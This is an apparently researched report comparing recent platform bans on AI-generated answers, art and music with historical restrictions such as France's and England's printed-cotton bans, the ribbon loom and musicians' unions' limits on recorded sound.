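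Two differences could explain why human sellers did so much worse on the stock-image platform. Every image there had the same price, so sellers could not attract new customers by charging less. Stock images are also finished before anyone buys them, whereas a commission requires someone to work out what the customer wants, which gave established artists an advantage even when AI did part of the drawing.

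### Bans on AI answers

Between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and April 2023, 18 communities in Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, banned AI-generated answers. Their volunteer moderators adopted the bans at different times, and most of the network's nearly 180 communities had none. This makes it possible to compare communities with and without bans, although the people who answer questions there are unpaid.

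*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of the communities that had a ban with 85 similar ones that didn't. After a ban, people asked about 13 per cent more questions. The number of answers per question didn't change, so volunteers wrote more answers in total.

However, askers waited longer for a good answer. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Under a ban, the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from roughly 17 per cent. A community that would have had 100 questions in a week, about 17 of them resolved within eight hours, instead had 113, with about 15 resolved in that time.

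These changes were limited to communities about subjects such as culture, the arts and everyday life, where questions rose by about 25 per cent and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Communities about science and technology showed no significant change in either. Ma and colleagues think that people with questions about life or culture care more about hearing from a person, and that AI had been helping volunteers write acceptable answers to such questions quickly. After the bans, questions and answers became longer and more personal.

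Removing AI answers probably does not explain the whole increase in questions. A detection program classed only 3.6 per cent of the answers in the study as AI-generated. That share fell sharply in communities with a ban, but few askers would have noticed. They may have responded more to the announcement that people would be answering.

Two other studies found that bans reduced activity. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, compared Stack Exchange forums that had bans with a weighted mix of forums that didn't. After the bans, questions and answers fell in number and quality, and fewer questions were resolved. They argue that some human answers were worse than the AI answers they replaced, and that the poorer answers discouraged people from asking questions. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a programming forum on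 Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's users wrote longer answers that earned more votes, but they posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people seem to have contributed for the first time.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of communities. Ma and colleagues say Wang and Zheng's evidence comes mostly from Stack Overflow, whereas the increase they found themselves came entirely from non-technical communities. Programmers had an especially good reason to leave, because ChatGPT could answer many of their questions directly. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports significant declines in both the number of users who stayed and the number who joined. Stack Overflow announced its ban within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the ban's effect is hard to separate from the chatbot's. The effect of a ban is easier to isolate in the non-technical communities,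 but some of them adopted their bans so early that there is little earlier data to compare with.

Ma and colleagues' results also come from a period when moderators were free to enforce the bans. At the end of May 2023, after the study period, the company told moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone over AI posts. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), moderators said this made it practically impossible to hold AI content back, and went on strike.

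### An art site that banned AI pictures

Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese site for illustrators, provides the most direct evidence about what artists do when a platform bans AI art. On 22 February 2023 it prohibited AI-generated pictures, said it would review those already on the site and threatened to punish violators. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose examined the ban in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. They also examined Lofter, a larger Chinese site that took the opposite approach and launched its own image generator on 6 March.

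They compared artists at the same point in their membership. For example, they compared artists who joined a year before the ban with artists who had joined three to seven months before them, and so had reached their first anniversary before the ban.

The increase on Graffiti Kingdom was small. In an average month, only about 16 per cent of the artists in the data posted anything. The ban raised that share by about 1.6 percentage points in the first month, 1.4 in the second and 0.9 in the third. A different calculation, based on the number of works, shows increases of about 19 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent in the second, but no reliable change in the third.

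How long the increase lasted depends on the comparison. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, says that activity returned to normal after about two months. When the researchers followed artists for six months and adjusted the comparison group for the longer period, they still found a slight increase at the end.

On Lofter, by contrast, activity fell by more than 15 per cent. Lofter took the generator down after two days and apologised, but its artists were still posting less six months later. The most popular artists cut back most, as did those who also posted on other sites. An early version of the research, which Lin cites, put the fall at 40 to 50 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on how the calculation treats the many months in which an artist posted nothing.

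Huang and colleagues argue that artists on both sites were responding more to what the decision signalled about their future there than to the tool or the enforcement of the rule. The evidence is strongest on Lofter, where the fall continued long after the generator was gone and only 7 per cent of the complaints were about the tool itself. The rest expressed wider fears, mainly that AI would replace artists, produce poor work and infringe their copyright. On Graffiti Kingdom, total activity rose even though the ban removed AI pictures from the count, so human artists must have more than made up for them.

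The role of enforcement on Graffiti Kingdom is still uncertain, because the site announced the ban, the review and the penalties together. Artists may have believed the promise only because penalties backed it. If they had later found the site full of AI pictures, the signal would presumably have lost its value.

Lofter's launch also came twelve days after Graffiti Kingdom's ban. Some artists probably used both sites, and those who were angry with Lofter could have posted more on Graffiti Kingdom. The comparison group can't remove this effect, because its members reached the same stage of membership months earlier, before either decision. Part of the increase may therefore have come from artists shifting their posts away from Lofter, which wouldn't happen if every site banned AI art.

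None of these figures measures what artists earned. More posts could even make things harder for each artist if the number of viewers stayed the same. But a platform needs artists to stay, and NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* concludes that how a platform introduces AI and describes the role of human creators can influence whether they do.

### Beginners and better models

There is much less evidence about people entering a trade than about those already in it. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) counts new artists on Pixiv. Between January and April 2022, 69,326 people who made pictures without AI posted for the first time. In the same months of 2023, after image generators had spread, 66,463 did, about 4 per cent fewer. There is no comparison group, so the number may have been falling anyway. When artists using AI are included, the number of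 newcomers rose from around 4,000 a week to 5,000.

A ban doesn't clearly help beginners either. The Stack Overflow study found fewer first-time contributors after the ban, perhaps because AI had made a first answer easier to write or because newcomers were going to ChatGPT instead. The Graffiti Kingdom estimates cover only artists who had joined at least several months before the ban, so they can't show whether the ban attracted newcomers.

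All of these results come from early tools. The Pixiv and Chinese commissions studies cover the winter of 2022–23, the Stack Exchange data end in April 2023, and even the stock-image data run only into 2024, although several of the papers appeared in 2025 or 2026. Ma and colleagues expect the difference between technical and non-technical communities to shrink, because language models in early 2023 were bad at the reasoning that technical answers require. Newer image generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so Pixiv's comic artists have probably lost much of their protection.

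Better models should increase displacement where buyers previously chose people because AI work wasn't good enough. Buyers might also order more things they would never have paid a person to make, so the share of AI sales that replace human work could rise or fall. Commercial clients on the Chinese commissions platform, who barely changed their behaviour in the first five months, would be an obvious group to study again.

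The newest sales figures, which run to mid-2026, come from the study of self-published novels that Krass reports. They reflect much stronger models and measure actual revenue, but Amazon allowed AI books throughout, so they can't show how much of the revenue from AI books would have gone to human authors under a ban. None of these studies covers the bans on AI music at Bandcamp and Tidal, which are too recent.

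## Whether a ban holds when others can still produce: printed cotton and the ribbon loom

The first bans on AI output date only from the end of 2022, so nobody can yet see what they do to a trade over several decades. Bans on printed cotton lasted much longer. To protect silk and wool weavers, France banned importing or printing it from 1686 to 1759, and England banned wearing most of it from 1721 to 1774.

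The bans on printed cotton are the closest historical parallel to a ban on AI output because they applied to a kind of product, whatever its quality. They also faced the same problem as a platform that bans AI songs: people elsewhere kept making the banned goods, and buyers still wanted them. German rulers had similar trouble with the ribbon loom, a machine that wove several ribbons at once.

### France's ban on printed cotton

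Indian printed cotton was light and bright, and its colours survived washing, which French printers could not yet manage. *First Impressions* (Crosby, 2015) finds that silk weavers asked for a ban first and that wool and linen makers joined them. Cloth was France's main export, so these trades had more influence than their share of about 5 per cent of the workforce would suggest.

More than eighty rulings followed. The government kept extending the ban and making exceptions to it, mostly for the French East India Company, whose main cargo was cotton.

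| Year | New restrictions | New exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1686 | Importing printed cotton; printing it in France | – |
| 1687 | – | Company may sell cargoes already on their way and have plain cotton printed |
| 1689 | Printing on linen and hemp | – |
| 1691 | Importing plain cotton and muslin | Company may land and sell cloth at Nantes if officials mark it |
| 1709 | Wearing, sewing or storing printed cotton | Marseille keeps its trading privileges; merchants may have plain cotton marked under an amnesty |
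| 1726 | Galleys for printers and sellers; death for armed smugglers in groups of three or more | – |

Crosby calls the 1709 law the most rigorous up to that point, though an earlier ruling, of 1705, had already outlawed wearing the cloth.

The exceptions made the ban very hard to enforce. Legal cloth carried a parchment tag with a lead seal, which a merchant could move to a smuggled piece. In 1689, an official searching shops and houses in Rouen seized 940 pieces, roughly 15,000 metres of cloth, in ten days. Some of it came from India and some from local workshops. One merchant told him he had bought his from the company, and others said they had owned theirs since before the ban or didn't know it covered all prints. The 1709 amnesty alone brought in more than 200,000 pieces of plain cotton and muslin, enough to supply the secret printers of Paris for a long time.

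### Whom the police punished

Much of the burden fell on people who bought the cloth. Percival (2023), in *Dare to wear*, studies 38 Paris police rulings from 1727 to 1738, which punished nearly 500 people for wearing or owning printed cotton. Most were women from the lower and middle classes, such as servants and the wives of artisans and merchants. One of them, a stocking maker named Saint-Claire, wore a gown and skirt with red and black flowers in public in the summer of 1729. She had to pay 200 livres, two-thirds of which went to the spies who had reported her. The police gave her clothes to the East India Company, which had a licence to sell them abroad.

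Saint-Claire and quite a few of the others, including cloth sellers and upholsterers, worked in textiles, so a law meant to protect textile workers was punishing some of them.

The rich had less to fear from the ban. In 1709 an inspector in Rouen complained that people of quality wore printed cotton the most, and trade delegates asked the king to stop the ladies of his court from wearing it. Crosby finds that aristocrats used the cloth throughout the ban and sometimes protected people facing prosecution.

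Enforcement came in bursts. Percival lists no rulings between August 1730 and August 1735, but those listed for 1736 record 181 offences. People's taste in clothes is unlikely to have changed that abruptly, so the figures probably reflect how hard the police were trying. Percival suspects that the ambition of the police chief, René Hérault, was part of the reason.

### Why smuggling paid

Smugglers had several sources of cloth. Merchants bought Indian cotton from the Dutch and English companies, and more came through Marseille from the eastern Mediterranean. *Genre, prohibition et commerce de détail* describes another route, from factories in Geneva and the Swiss cantons through Savoy and the principality of Dombes into the Lyonnais and Dauphiné. The Lyonnais is the region around Lyon, so smugglers were bringing the cloth into the centre of the French silk trade.

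Some of the Swiss supply may have come from people France had driven out. In 1685, a year before the ban, Louis XIV ended toleration of Protestants. Burghartz says in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus* that many cotton printers and traders then left for Geneva and western Switzerland, where they opened workshops. Crosby is more cautious because nobody knows how many of the refugees had been printers.

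Inside France, gangs that already smuggled salt added cotton to their loads and used the same routes. The salt tax could be a hundred times higher on one side of a river than on the other, so these gangs had experience moving goods at night and bribing guards, some of whom went unpaid for long periods.

A smuggler's expected profit on a piece of cloth is:

profit = (1 − q) × P − c − q × F

P is the price in France, c is the cost of buying and carrying the cloth, q is the chance that officers catch the smuggler and seize the cloth, and F is the penalty in money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece costs 25 livres to buy and carry and sells for 50. If officers catch one smuggler in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200 livres to make the trade unprofitable. If they catch four in ten, a penalty above 12.50 livres is enough.

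The French government mostly raised the penalty, F. From 1726 it could send people who printed or sold the cloth to the galleys, warships rowed by convicts. In the Vivarais, in southern France, courts hanged 77 men and sent 631 to the galleys for smuggling between 1730 and 1780. The records group cotton with salt and tobacco, so they don't show how many of these men had carried cotton. But the chance of being caught, q, stayed low. By 1733 the finance minister, Philibert Orry, was complaining that the gangs outnumbered his brigades and scattered before anyone could catch them with the goods.

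Officials also had little reason to enforce the ban more strictly. They often paid for searches themselves and hoped that the treasury would reimburse them. The East India Company took charge of confiscated cloth on condition of selling it abroad, but storing and shipping it was expensive, and Crosby suspects that some of it went back on sale in France. Crowds sometimes took confiscated cloth back, as in Troyes in 1709, when as many as 1,500 people stormed a public burning and seized it.

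### Why France kept the ban for so long

Crosby argues that protecting the old trades explains why the ban began but not why it lasted 73 years. Officials feared that low-quality French prints would damage the country's reputation for fine cloth, and they didn't know how to regulate a craft they barely understood. From 1700, delegates from the main cities sat on the council that advised on trade, which let textile makers regularly make their case. The company's directors and the tax collectors took a share of the fines.

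The ban also let people blame cotton printing for the textile trade's troubles. War and famine had cut demand for cloth, foreign markets had closed, and 200,000 to 300,000 Protestants, many of them skilled textile workers, fled France between 1685 and 1715. The weavers said that printing workshops were taking their workers. Crosby calls this a fiction, since there were few workshops and a printer needed only a boy to help him, and says it hid the effects of the king's religious policy.

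That answers the complaint about labour better than the complaint about sales. A trade that produces a lot with few workers can take many customers from one that needs many workers, and AI image generators are an extreme example. The Rouen inspector who complained about fashionable ladies in 1709 blamed the near collapse of local manufacturing on expensive bread, scarce money and women's switch to printed cotton. It is still hard to say how much each contributed.

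The weavers' forecasts don't help us judge the ban's effect. Rouen's manufacturers said repeal would reduce 50,000 families to misery, and Lyon's said 200,000 households would lose their living. Lyon's silk output had tripled by 1690, but that growth had begun under government policies of the late 1660s, so the ban can't have caused much of it.

Opposition weakened when some of the protected trades saw that they could print cloth themselves. Normandy's linen makers had been among the most active opponents of cotton printing, but by the 1730s the region's chamber of commerce wanted to develop printing on linen and wool. Secret printers already printed mainly on linen, which was easier to get than cotton.

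The finance minister Étienne de Silhouette ended the ban in 1759. Four years later, the chemist Pierre-Joseph Macquer wrote that more than 100 printing works had opened and nearly 80 had failed. For the first decade, owners had to bring in skilled workers from Holland, Germany and Switzerland. Even so, the works that Christophe-Philippe Oberkampf founded at Jouy, near Versailles, grew into the largest in Europe. Crosby concludes that the ban held French printing back but did it no permanent damage. In 1785 France banned foreign prints again, this time to protect its own printers.

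### England and the exemption for mixed cloth

England began with a narrower rule, an Act of 1700 that banned imports of printed calico, the English name for Indian cotton, but allowed imports of plain calico. *Calico Madams and South Sea Cheats* (2024) describes how English workshops then began printing the plain cloth themselves, which left the weavers competing with printers in England instead of India.

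In June 1719 thousands of weavers rioted in London. They tore calico dresses off women in the street and threw acid on some of them. More than a hundred petitions for a total ban reached Parliament that winter. The House of Commons passed a bill, but it failed in the House of Lords in May 1720, apparently because of the East India Company's influence. Parliament passed a ban in March 1721, after the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares had made economic unrest more alarming. Daniel Defoe, who wrote for the weavers, said that people had already begun to give up calico before the ban. Fear of attack probably caused some of the decline in calico wearing that was later credited to the law.

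The 1721 Act, which the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus quotes in *The Calico Acts*, forbade people to wear printed or painted cotton or furnish their homes with it, whether it came from India or England. Plain white cotton remained legal, and printers could still make the banned cloth for export.

The wording also covered cloth "mixed" with cotton but left it unclear whether blends of cotton and linen were legal. Parliament explicitly allowed printed blends in the Manchester Act of 1736, and they became the usual printed cloth in Britain. Buyers could now legally get a flowered dress without buying silk or wool, although the tax on the cheapest printed blends could reach 25 per cent of the price. Parliament repealed the ban on printed cotton in 1774.

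A rule that bans only wholly AI-generated songs contains a similar exemption. If listeners care only about how a song sounds, a generated track with a human singer can satisfy the same demand, and the musicians who would have played on it still lose the work. The parallel isn't exact, because British makers did not invent blends to get round the law. They already used linen for the lengthwise threads of a cloth, because hand spinners could not produce strong enough cotton thread at a reasonable cost.

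### What the English weavers gained

London's silk-weaving trade did well in the decades after the ban, and Farrell (2014), in *Silk and globalisation in eighteenth-century London*, calls the eighteenth century its golden age. But he attributes this success to overseas connections, including raw silk from Italy and Asia and customers in North America and the West Indies. The ban on wearing calico in Britain did not help sales in colonies such as Virginia. Farrell also notes that the weavers were often out of work, so the trade's success did not always benefit them.

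Wool also remained a large industry. Pseudoerasmus cites estimates that wool's share of British industrial output was about twelve times cotton's in 1770 and roughly equal to it in 1800. The ban may have helped wool keep its lead, but hand-spun cotton was still too expensive for many uses, which would have slowed cotton's growth anyway. None of these figures measures weavers' wages.

Although that lead was eventually lost, the ban lasted 53 years, longer than most weavers' working lives. If it did preserve their sales, the weavers who rioted for it in 1719 got what they wanted, and the shock fell on a later generation.

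### Whether the ban helped British cotton

Some historians think the ban helped create the cotton industry that later overtook wool. Joseph Inikori and Prasannan Parthasarathi argue that keeping Indian cloth out of the home market gave British makers time to learn, while competing with it overseas forced them to improve. Patrick O'Brien and his co-authors say Britain's rules struck a useful balance between the stricter French ban and the open Dutch market.

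Pseudoerasmus disagrees, partly because the ban applied to British printed cotton as well as Indian. He also doubts that a protected market taught spinners and weavers much. They worked at home, a spinning wheel cost about a shilling, and a larger industry did not make each worker more productive. He estimates that goods competing with Indian cloth used at most 17 per cent of Britain's raw cotton in 1765, and more likely 10 per cent. The rest went into products such as stockings and heavy velvets, which gave inventors a reason to improve spinning with or without a ban. He concludes that the ban may have delayed mechanisation by decades, though he calls this plausible rather than proven.

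He makes an exception for printing, which took expensive equipment and long practice. The French experience supports him. English printers could print for export and on blended cloth, so they kept learning, while French printers had to hide and had fallen well behind by 1759. The two countries differed in many other ways, but a ban on making something seems to damage a country's skills more than a ban on using it at home.

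### The ribbon loom

A worker at a ribbon loom could weave up to sixteen ribbons at once. According to a popular story, the authorities in Danzig had the loom's inventor secretly strangled or drowned to protect ribbon weavers' jobs. The story comes from a book printed in Venice decades after the supposed murder, and it is best treated as a legend.

The real restrictions were less dramatic. Leiden's magistrates prohibited the ribbon loom after weavers protested. Burghartz says the Dutch authorities tightly limited its use and forbade anyone to take one abroad. In 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one from Haarlem to the Swiss city of Basel and persuaded the city council to allow it. By 1670 there were 22 in use. One smuggled loom was enough to defeat the export ban, much as one leak made NovelAI's image generator available to anyone.

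Basel's guild weavers complained that same year. They feared the new competition and worried that German states would shut out all Basel ribbons as inferior goods. The council sided with the merchants, who had offered to pay an export tax on ribbons from the new looms. The work spread to the countryside, where, according to the Basel Historical Museum, cottage weavers operated the looms.

In 1685 the Holy Roman Emperor, whose empire covered most German lands, banned the sale of goods woven on ribbon looms. Basel nevertheless became the empire's leading supplier of silk ribbon during that decade. In 1719 trimming makers in Augsburg got the ban renewed, and Basel's merchants warned that thousands of people would starve. Basel's diplomats achieved little at the emperor's court in Vienna. But the ban depended on cities that earned money from the prohibited trade, and in Frankfurt the diplomats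 reached a fairly cheap settlement that kept the city's trade fair open to Basel's merchants.

Prussia stopped resisting the new ribbon looms in 1749. Its guild weavers had held the exclusive right to make ribbon since 1735, but their looms were slower, and large amounts of cheaper ribbon were arriving from Switzerland and Holland. Frederick II therefore allowed the guild weavers to use the new looms themselves and to train apprentices on them. He also forbade anyone to treat weavers who did so as having broken guild rules. This at least gave the threatened workers a chance to earn something from the machine, whereas in Basel the profits went mainly to merchants.

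Guilds opposed the loom but may have helped it spread. In a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), the historian Ulrich Pfister points out that guilds trained the people whose skills the loom required. This bears on the dispute over whether guilds held back new techniques, but it would have been little help to weavers who lost work to the loom.

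### When banned goods get through

Leakage depends first on whether the protected workers can supply what buyers want. A restriction protecting silk dyers held in Basel. In the early eighteenth century, ribbon merchants there complained that the guild dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as deep red, and the merchants sent much of their yarn to Zurich, Bern and Holland. In 1745 the council banned the merchants from dyeing silk themselves. Burghartz finds no further complaints after the ban. The dyers seem to have adapted to the merchants' needs, the council let them hire more workers as demand grew, and the merchants gained a say in prices. French silk weavers, by contrast, could not offer anything like a washable cotton print.

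A ban's effect also depends on who makes it and how far it reaches. The Dutch could restrict looms in their own towns but not in Basel, and the emperor could ban Basel's ribbons but needed Frankfurt to turn them away. A platform is in a similar position when it bans AI pictures and a competitor allows them. Sellers who leave lose their market if most buyers are on the platform with the ban, but if buyers can leave as easily as sellers, the ban mostly moves sales to the competitor.

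Evasion inside the ban's territory depends heavily on how much similar work is legal. Anyone could see from across the street that a flowered skirt was printed cotton. But once the French government allowed some printed cotton, officials had to find out where each piece had come from and when. Every exemption, even a sensible one, makes a ban harder to enforce in this way. Exemptions can still be worthwhile, since the English rule for blends spared many printers and buyers and apparently did little harm to the silk trade.

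### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI production can move abroad more easily than cotton printing could, because anyone can send a generated picture to another country in a second, whereas smugglers had to carry cotton over a border.

Buyers, however, have less reason to break a ban on AI output than the French had to break the ban on printed cotton. The Indian prints sold in France were expensive and better than anything French printers could make, and some women risked a heavy fine to wear them. Few listeners are likely to seek out banned background music when they can play a similar track by a person at no extra cost. The current bans on AI output, such as those on Tidal and Pixiv, also don't punish the audience, so they avoid the cruellest part of the French law, its treatment of women like Saint-Claire.

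Any gain the cotton bans brought French and English weavers also came partly at the expense of Indian weavers and painters, who lost customers. A ban on AI songs takes income from people who make songs with AI, but it does not hurt a comparable workforce that spent years learning to make the banned goods by hand.

The largest difference is that an AI picture may look exactly like one a person made. The emperor's ban on ribbons is a better guide here than the bans on cotton, because it depended on how a ribbon was woven, not how it looked. An inspector at a trade fair who could not tell how a ribbon was woven would have had to take the seller's word.

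## Whether a ban can be traded for payment: musicians and recorded sound

In the twentieth century, musicians' unions in the United States and Britain tried to restrict records, mostly so that they could bargain. The weavers who wanted printed cotton off the streets had nothing to gain from letting some of it back, but musicians were usually willing to allow more recording, or more records on the air, if employers hired more players or paid into a fund.

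### How cinemas replaced their orchestras

Silent films gave many musicians work playing in theatres while the film ran. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, counts 22,000 such musicians in American theatres in 1926, nearly a fifth of the membership of the AFM, the American musicians' union. That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film.

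A cinema with fifteen musicians at $60 a week paid them $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large cinema cost no more than $15,000, so replacing the musicians could cover its price in about four months, leaving aside running costs. Union contracts delayed the change, and theatres still employed more than 19,000 musicians in 1929. A year later they employed fewer than 14,000, and the number soon settled at around 5,000. The Depression caused some of the fall, but the jobs didn't come back when it ended. In 1950 only 458 theatres employed musicians, compared with 4,000 at one time.

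Few of the displaced players found other work in music. By 1929 symphony orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy. Film studios needed about 200 musicians to record soundtracks and paid them $500 a week, more than eight times what the pit players in the example earned. Hundreds of others moved to Los Angeles hoping for these jobs, and almost all went home without one.

Some of the union's branches wanted members to stop recording for films. Joseph Weber, its president, refused, because he thought nobody could block a technology permanently and expected the studios to lure good players out of the union with guaranteed salaries. Instead, he spent nearly $1 million over two years campaigning against "canned music". More than three million people returned coupons supporting live players, but returning a coupon required no sacrifice, and the cinemas cared more about their own costs. Leiter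 thinks the campaign slowed the loss of jobs slightly.

### The recording stoppage of 1942 to 1944

Radio stations also began to play records in place of live performers. The AFM had "for home use only" printed on records and supported lawsuits against stations that ignored the notice. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that an orchestra leader's rights in a performance ended when the record was sold. American musicians therefore had no legal way to keep records off the air or charge stations for them.

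James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago branch, had argued since 1929 that musicians differed from other workers displaced by machines, because they made the recordings that replaced them and could stop. Chicago's musicians refused to record for 18 months in 1937 and 1938, which cost them about $250,000 in wages. The union also threatened a national stoppage. To avert it, the radio networks and their affiliates agreed to hire more musicians, adding $2 million to the $3.5 million a year they had been spending. The agreement lapsed in 1940, after the Justice Department called it illegal.

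Petrillo became the union's president that year. He first recruited the main groups of professionals outside the union, solo instrumentalists and the Boston Symphony Orchestra, so that record companies would have almost nobody else to hire. On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped recording.

Petrillo's real target was radio, but stations bought only about 1 per cent of records, while homes bought 80 per cent and jukebox operators 19 per cent. The stoppage therefore deprived ordinary buyers of new records to put pressure on broadcasters. In a Gallup poll, 73 per cent of people wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo. The government sought an order under antitrust law to send the musicians back to work, but the courts treated the stoppage as a labour dispute and refused.

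For six months the union did not say what payment it wanted. In February 1943 it proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for reducing unemployment among musicians. The companies objected to supporting people they had never employed. They also objected that the union alone would decide how to spend the money, according to *The silence was deafening*, an account from the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM.

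The companies could wait because they had stockpiled recordings before the strike and kept reissuing old ones. They recorded singers with choirs that imitated an orchestra, until Petrillo warned the leading singers not to take part. They also tried harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union's rules didn't cover, and a few bootleg discs appeared under names such as Peter Piper. Some records arrived from Mexico and Cuba, though the Music Performance Trust Fund, the successor to the fund Petrillo wanted, says attempts to break the strike by recording there failed. British musicians supported the strike by refusing to make records for export to America.

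Records contained shellac from India, and a wartime shortage kept companies from pressing as many discs as usual. Leiter thinks this shortage made the stoppage easier for companies to bear, whereas the trust fund describes the record industry as in free fall by the summer of 1943. Both could be right if the lack of shellac held down output more than the lack of musicians did in the first year.

Decca settled in September 1943, and most other companies followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year. The National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work in June 1944, and in October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply. Petrillo had once promised to end the stoppage if the president requested it, but he refused to give the last two companies better terms than the other companies had accepted.

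Columbia and RCA gave in that November, mainly because of their competitors. The government had increased the supply of shellac, so Decca could sell large numbers of new songs that the two companies couldn't record. The violinist Jascha Heifetz had already ended his exclusive contract with RCA and signed with Decca, and other performers seemed likely to follow.

### What the record fund bought

Companies paid a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc and five cents on a two-dollar record, or 0.7 to 2.5 per cent of the price. By the end of 1947 they had contributed more than $4.5 million. The union spent nearly all of it over the next few years on free concerts and dances at places such as schools and veterans' hospitals. Leiter counts nearly 19,000 performances, providing more than 450,000 single engagements for musicians.

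That comes to about $10 an engagement. Assuming a full-time musician played 250 engagements a year, the fund provided the equivalent of about 600 full-time jobs for three years, compared with the roughly 17,000 that cinemas had cut. In practice, it gave many people a little extra work. Some members complained that local officials gave the engagements to favourites who already had jobs.

Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) calls him the enemy of recording musicians. They lost millions of dollars in wages during the 27-month stoppage, and the royalties went to the fund rather than to the musicians who had played on the records. Even if the fund eventually paid out as much as the strikers had lost, much of that money went to other musicians. Pay for recording sessions rose by 37.5 per cent in 1946, but the union might have won that increase without a stoppage.

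The settlement did very little about radio, the original target. Stations paid nothing towards the fund and could play as many records as before. The trust fund says that live radio work increased during the stoppage because stations lacked new records, but that gain didn't last. By 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 AM stations employed musicians steadily, providing 2,450 jobs.

### Congress and the stoppage of 1948

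Petrillo also pressured broadcasters directly. When a station used amateurs or players from outside the area, the union often made it pay for local "standby" musicians as well. In 1942 the union required a standby band for a naval band's broadcast from a training station's graduation. It also tried to keep school orchestras off the air, including one at a summer music camp in Interlochen, Michigan, whose concerts NBC had broadcast since 1930.

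Leiter considers this a serious mistake, because such broadcasts were too rare to take much work from musicians, and keeping children off the radio made the union look bad. Congress responded with the Lea Act of 1946, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed. The Act ended the standby system but left musicians free to refuse to make records.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 stopped employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, such as the record fund. When the record contracts expired at the end of that year, Petrillo called a second stoppage, which lasted for most of 1948. It ended when the companies agreed to pay into a new fund under an independent trustee, so the payments continued but the union no longer controlled the money.

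### Britain's limits on records

British musicians kept records off the air for much longer, with the help of copyright. A court ruled in 1933 that a record company could stop a café from playing its records without permission. The main companies then set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to sell licences. Its licences to the BBC allowed a fixed number of hours of records, known as "needletime". *Negotiating needletime* (Cloonan, 2016) traces the limits on the BBC's main domestic radio services.

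| Period | Hours of records a week | BBC's yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 14 for each station | £20,000 |
| 1947–50 | 30, falling to 22 | £65,000 |
| 1952 | 22 in total | £70,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.12 million |
| Mid-1980s | 162 | £5 million |

The later fees also covered television and other services, so dividing them by the hours would overstate the price of an hour on national radio.

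The Musicians' Union had no formal part in these licences, but it could threaten to stop its members recording. The American stoppages worried PPL, and its companies believed at first that radio play reduced record sales. In 1946 PPL promised the union a gradual cut in the BBC's hours and 12.5 per cent of its net income on behalf of unnamed session players. The union spent the money on live music in general, including a loan to the London Symphony Orchestra.

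Each time the BBC wanted more hours of records, the union could ask for jobs in return. In 1964 the union dropped its objections to 47 extra hours, and the BBC agreed to create a training orchestra for about 65 young players, which lasted from 1966 to 1977. A deal in 1978 guaranteed how much the BBC would spend on musicians. In 1980 the BBC was short of money and planned to close five of its eleven orchestras. Its musicians went on strike, PPL refused to let it fill the gaps with extra records, and the BBC kept three of the five orchestras.

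Those three orchestras are among the clearest signs that needletime helped to preserve jobs, although the strike may have mattered more. Former union officials also credit needletime with creating a lot of session work, especially in London. But Cloonan found a lack of empirical research on whether records caused unemployment among musicians. The BBC was committed to live music until at least the mid-1960s, so it would probably have employed many of these players even without needletime.

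### How stations got round the limits

By the 1960s, listeners wanted far more pop records than the BBC could play. Radio Caroline began broadcasting from a ship in 1964, and other pirate stations followed, playing records around the clock without a licence from PPL. In 1967, Parliament made it illegal to supply the ships. The BBC launched Radio 1 that year to replace the pirate stations, but with only seven extra hours of needletime a week. The new station had its own dance bands perform current hits, let its presenters talk at length and shared evening programmes with Radio 2.

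Some of the substitutes were better than the records. Cloonan points out in *Getting the Needle* that the limits led the BBC to record special performances by the Beatles and many of the bands on John Peel's programmes. Listeners got music they wouldn't otherwise have heard, though many would presumably have preferred the hit record to a dance band's imitation of it.

The limits also divided musicians. The union was mainly concerned with orchestral players, who feared losing work to records, while pop musicians needed radio to sell theirs. Protecting orchestral jobs could therefore reduce a new band's chance of a hit. By the 1970s BBC executives were complaining that they paid record companies to advertise the companies' own products.

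When commercial radio began in 1973, its stations could play records for up to half their airtime, with a maximum of nine hours a day. They also had to spend at least 3 per cent of their advertising income on live music. Their complaints about both the limit and the cost helped end the system.

### Why the competition authorities objected

The government had been asked to act before, but a minister explained that the Monopolies Commission couldn't investigate the musicians' practice so far as it concerned contracts of service (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1967). Two decades later, ministers approached the problem through PPL's licences. Douglas Hurd, the Home Secretary, wanted to stop PPL rationing records by quantity as well as by price, according to *Broadcasting of Records* (Godfrey, 1988), a file of government correspondence.

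In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission accepted that record companies should license their records together, since small companies could hardly negotiate with every station and enforce their rights alone. But PPL had a near-monopoly of popular records, and the commission concluded that PPL should stop limiting the hours that stations could play records and stop requiring large discotheques to hire musicians. It said stations should be able to play whatever they liked for a fair fee.

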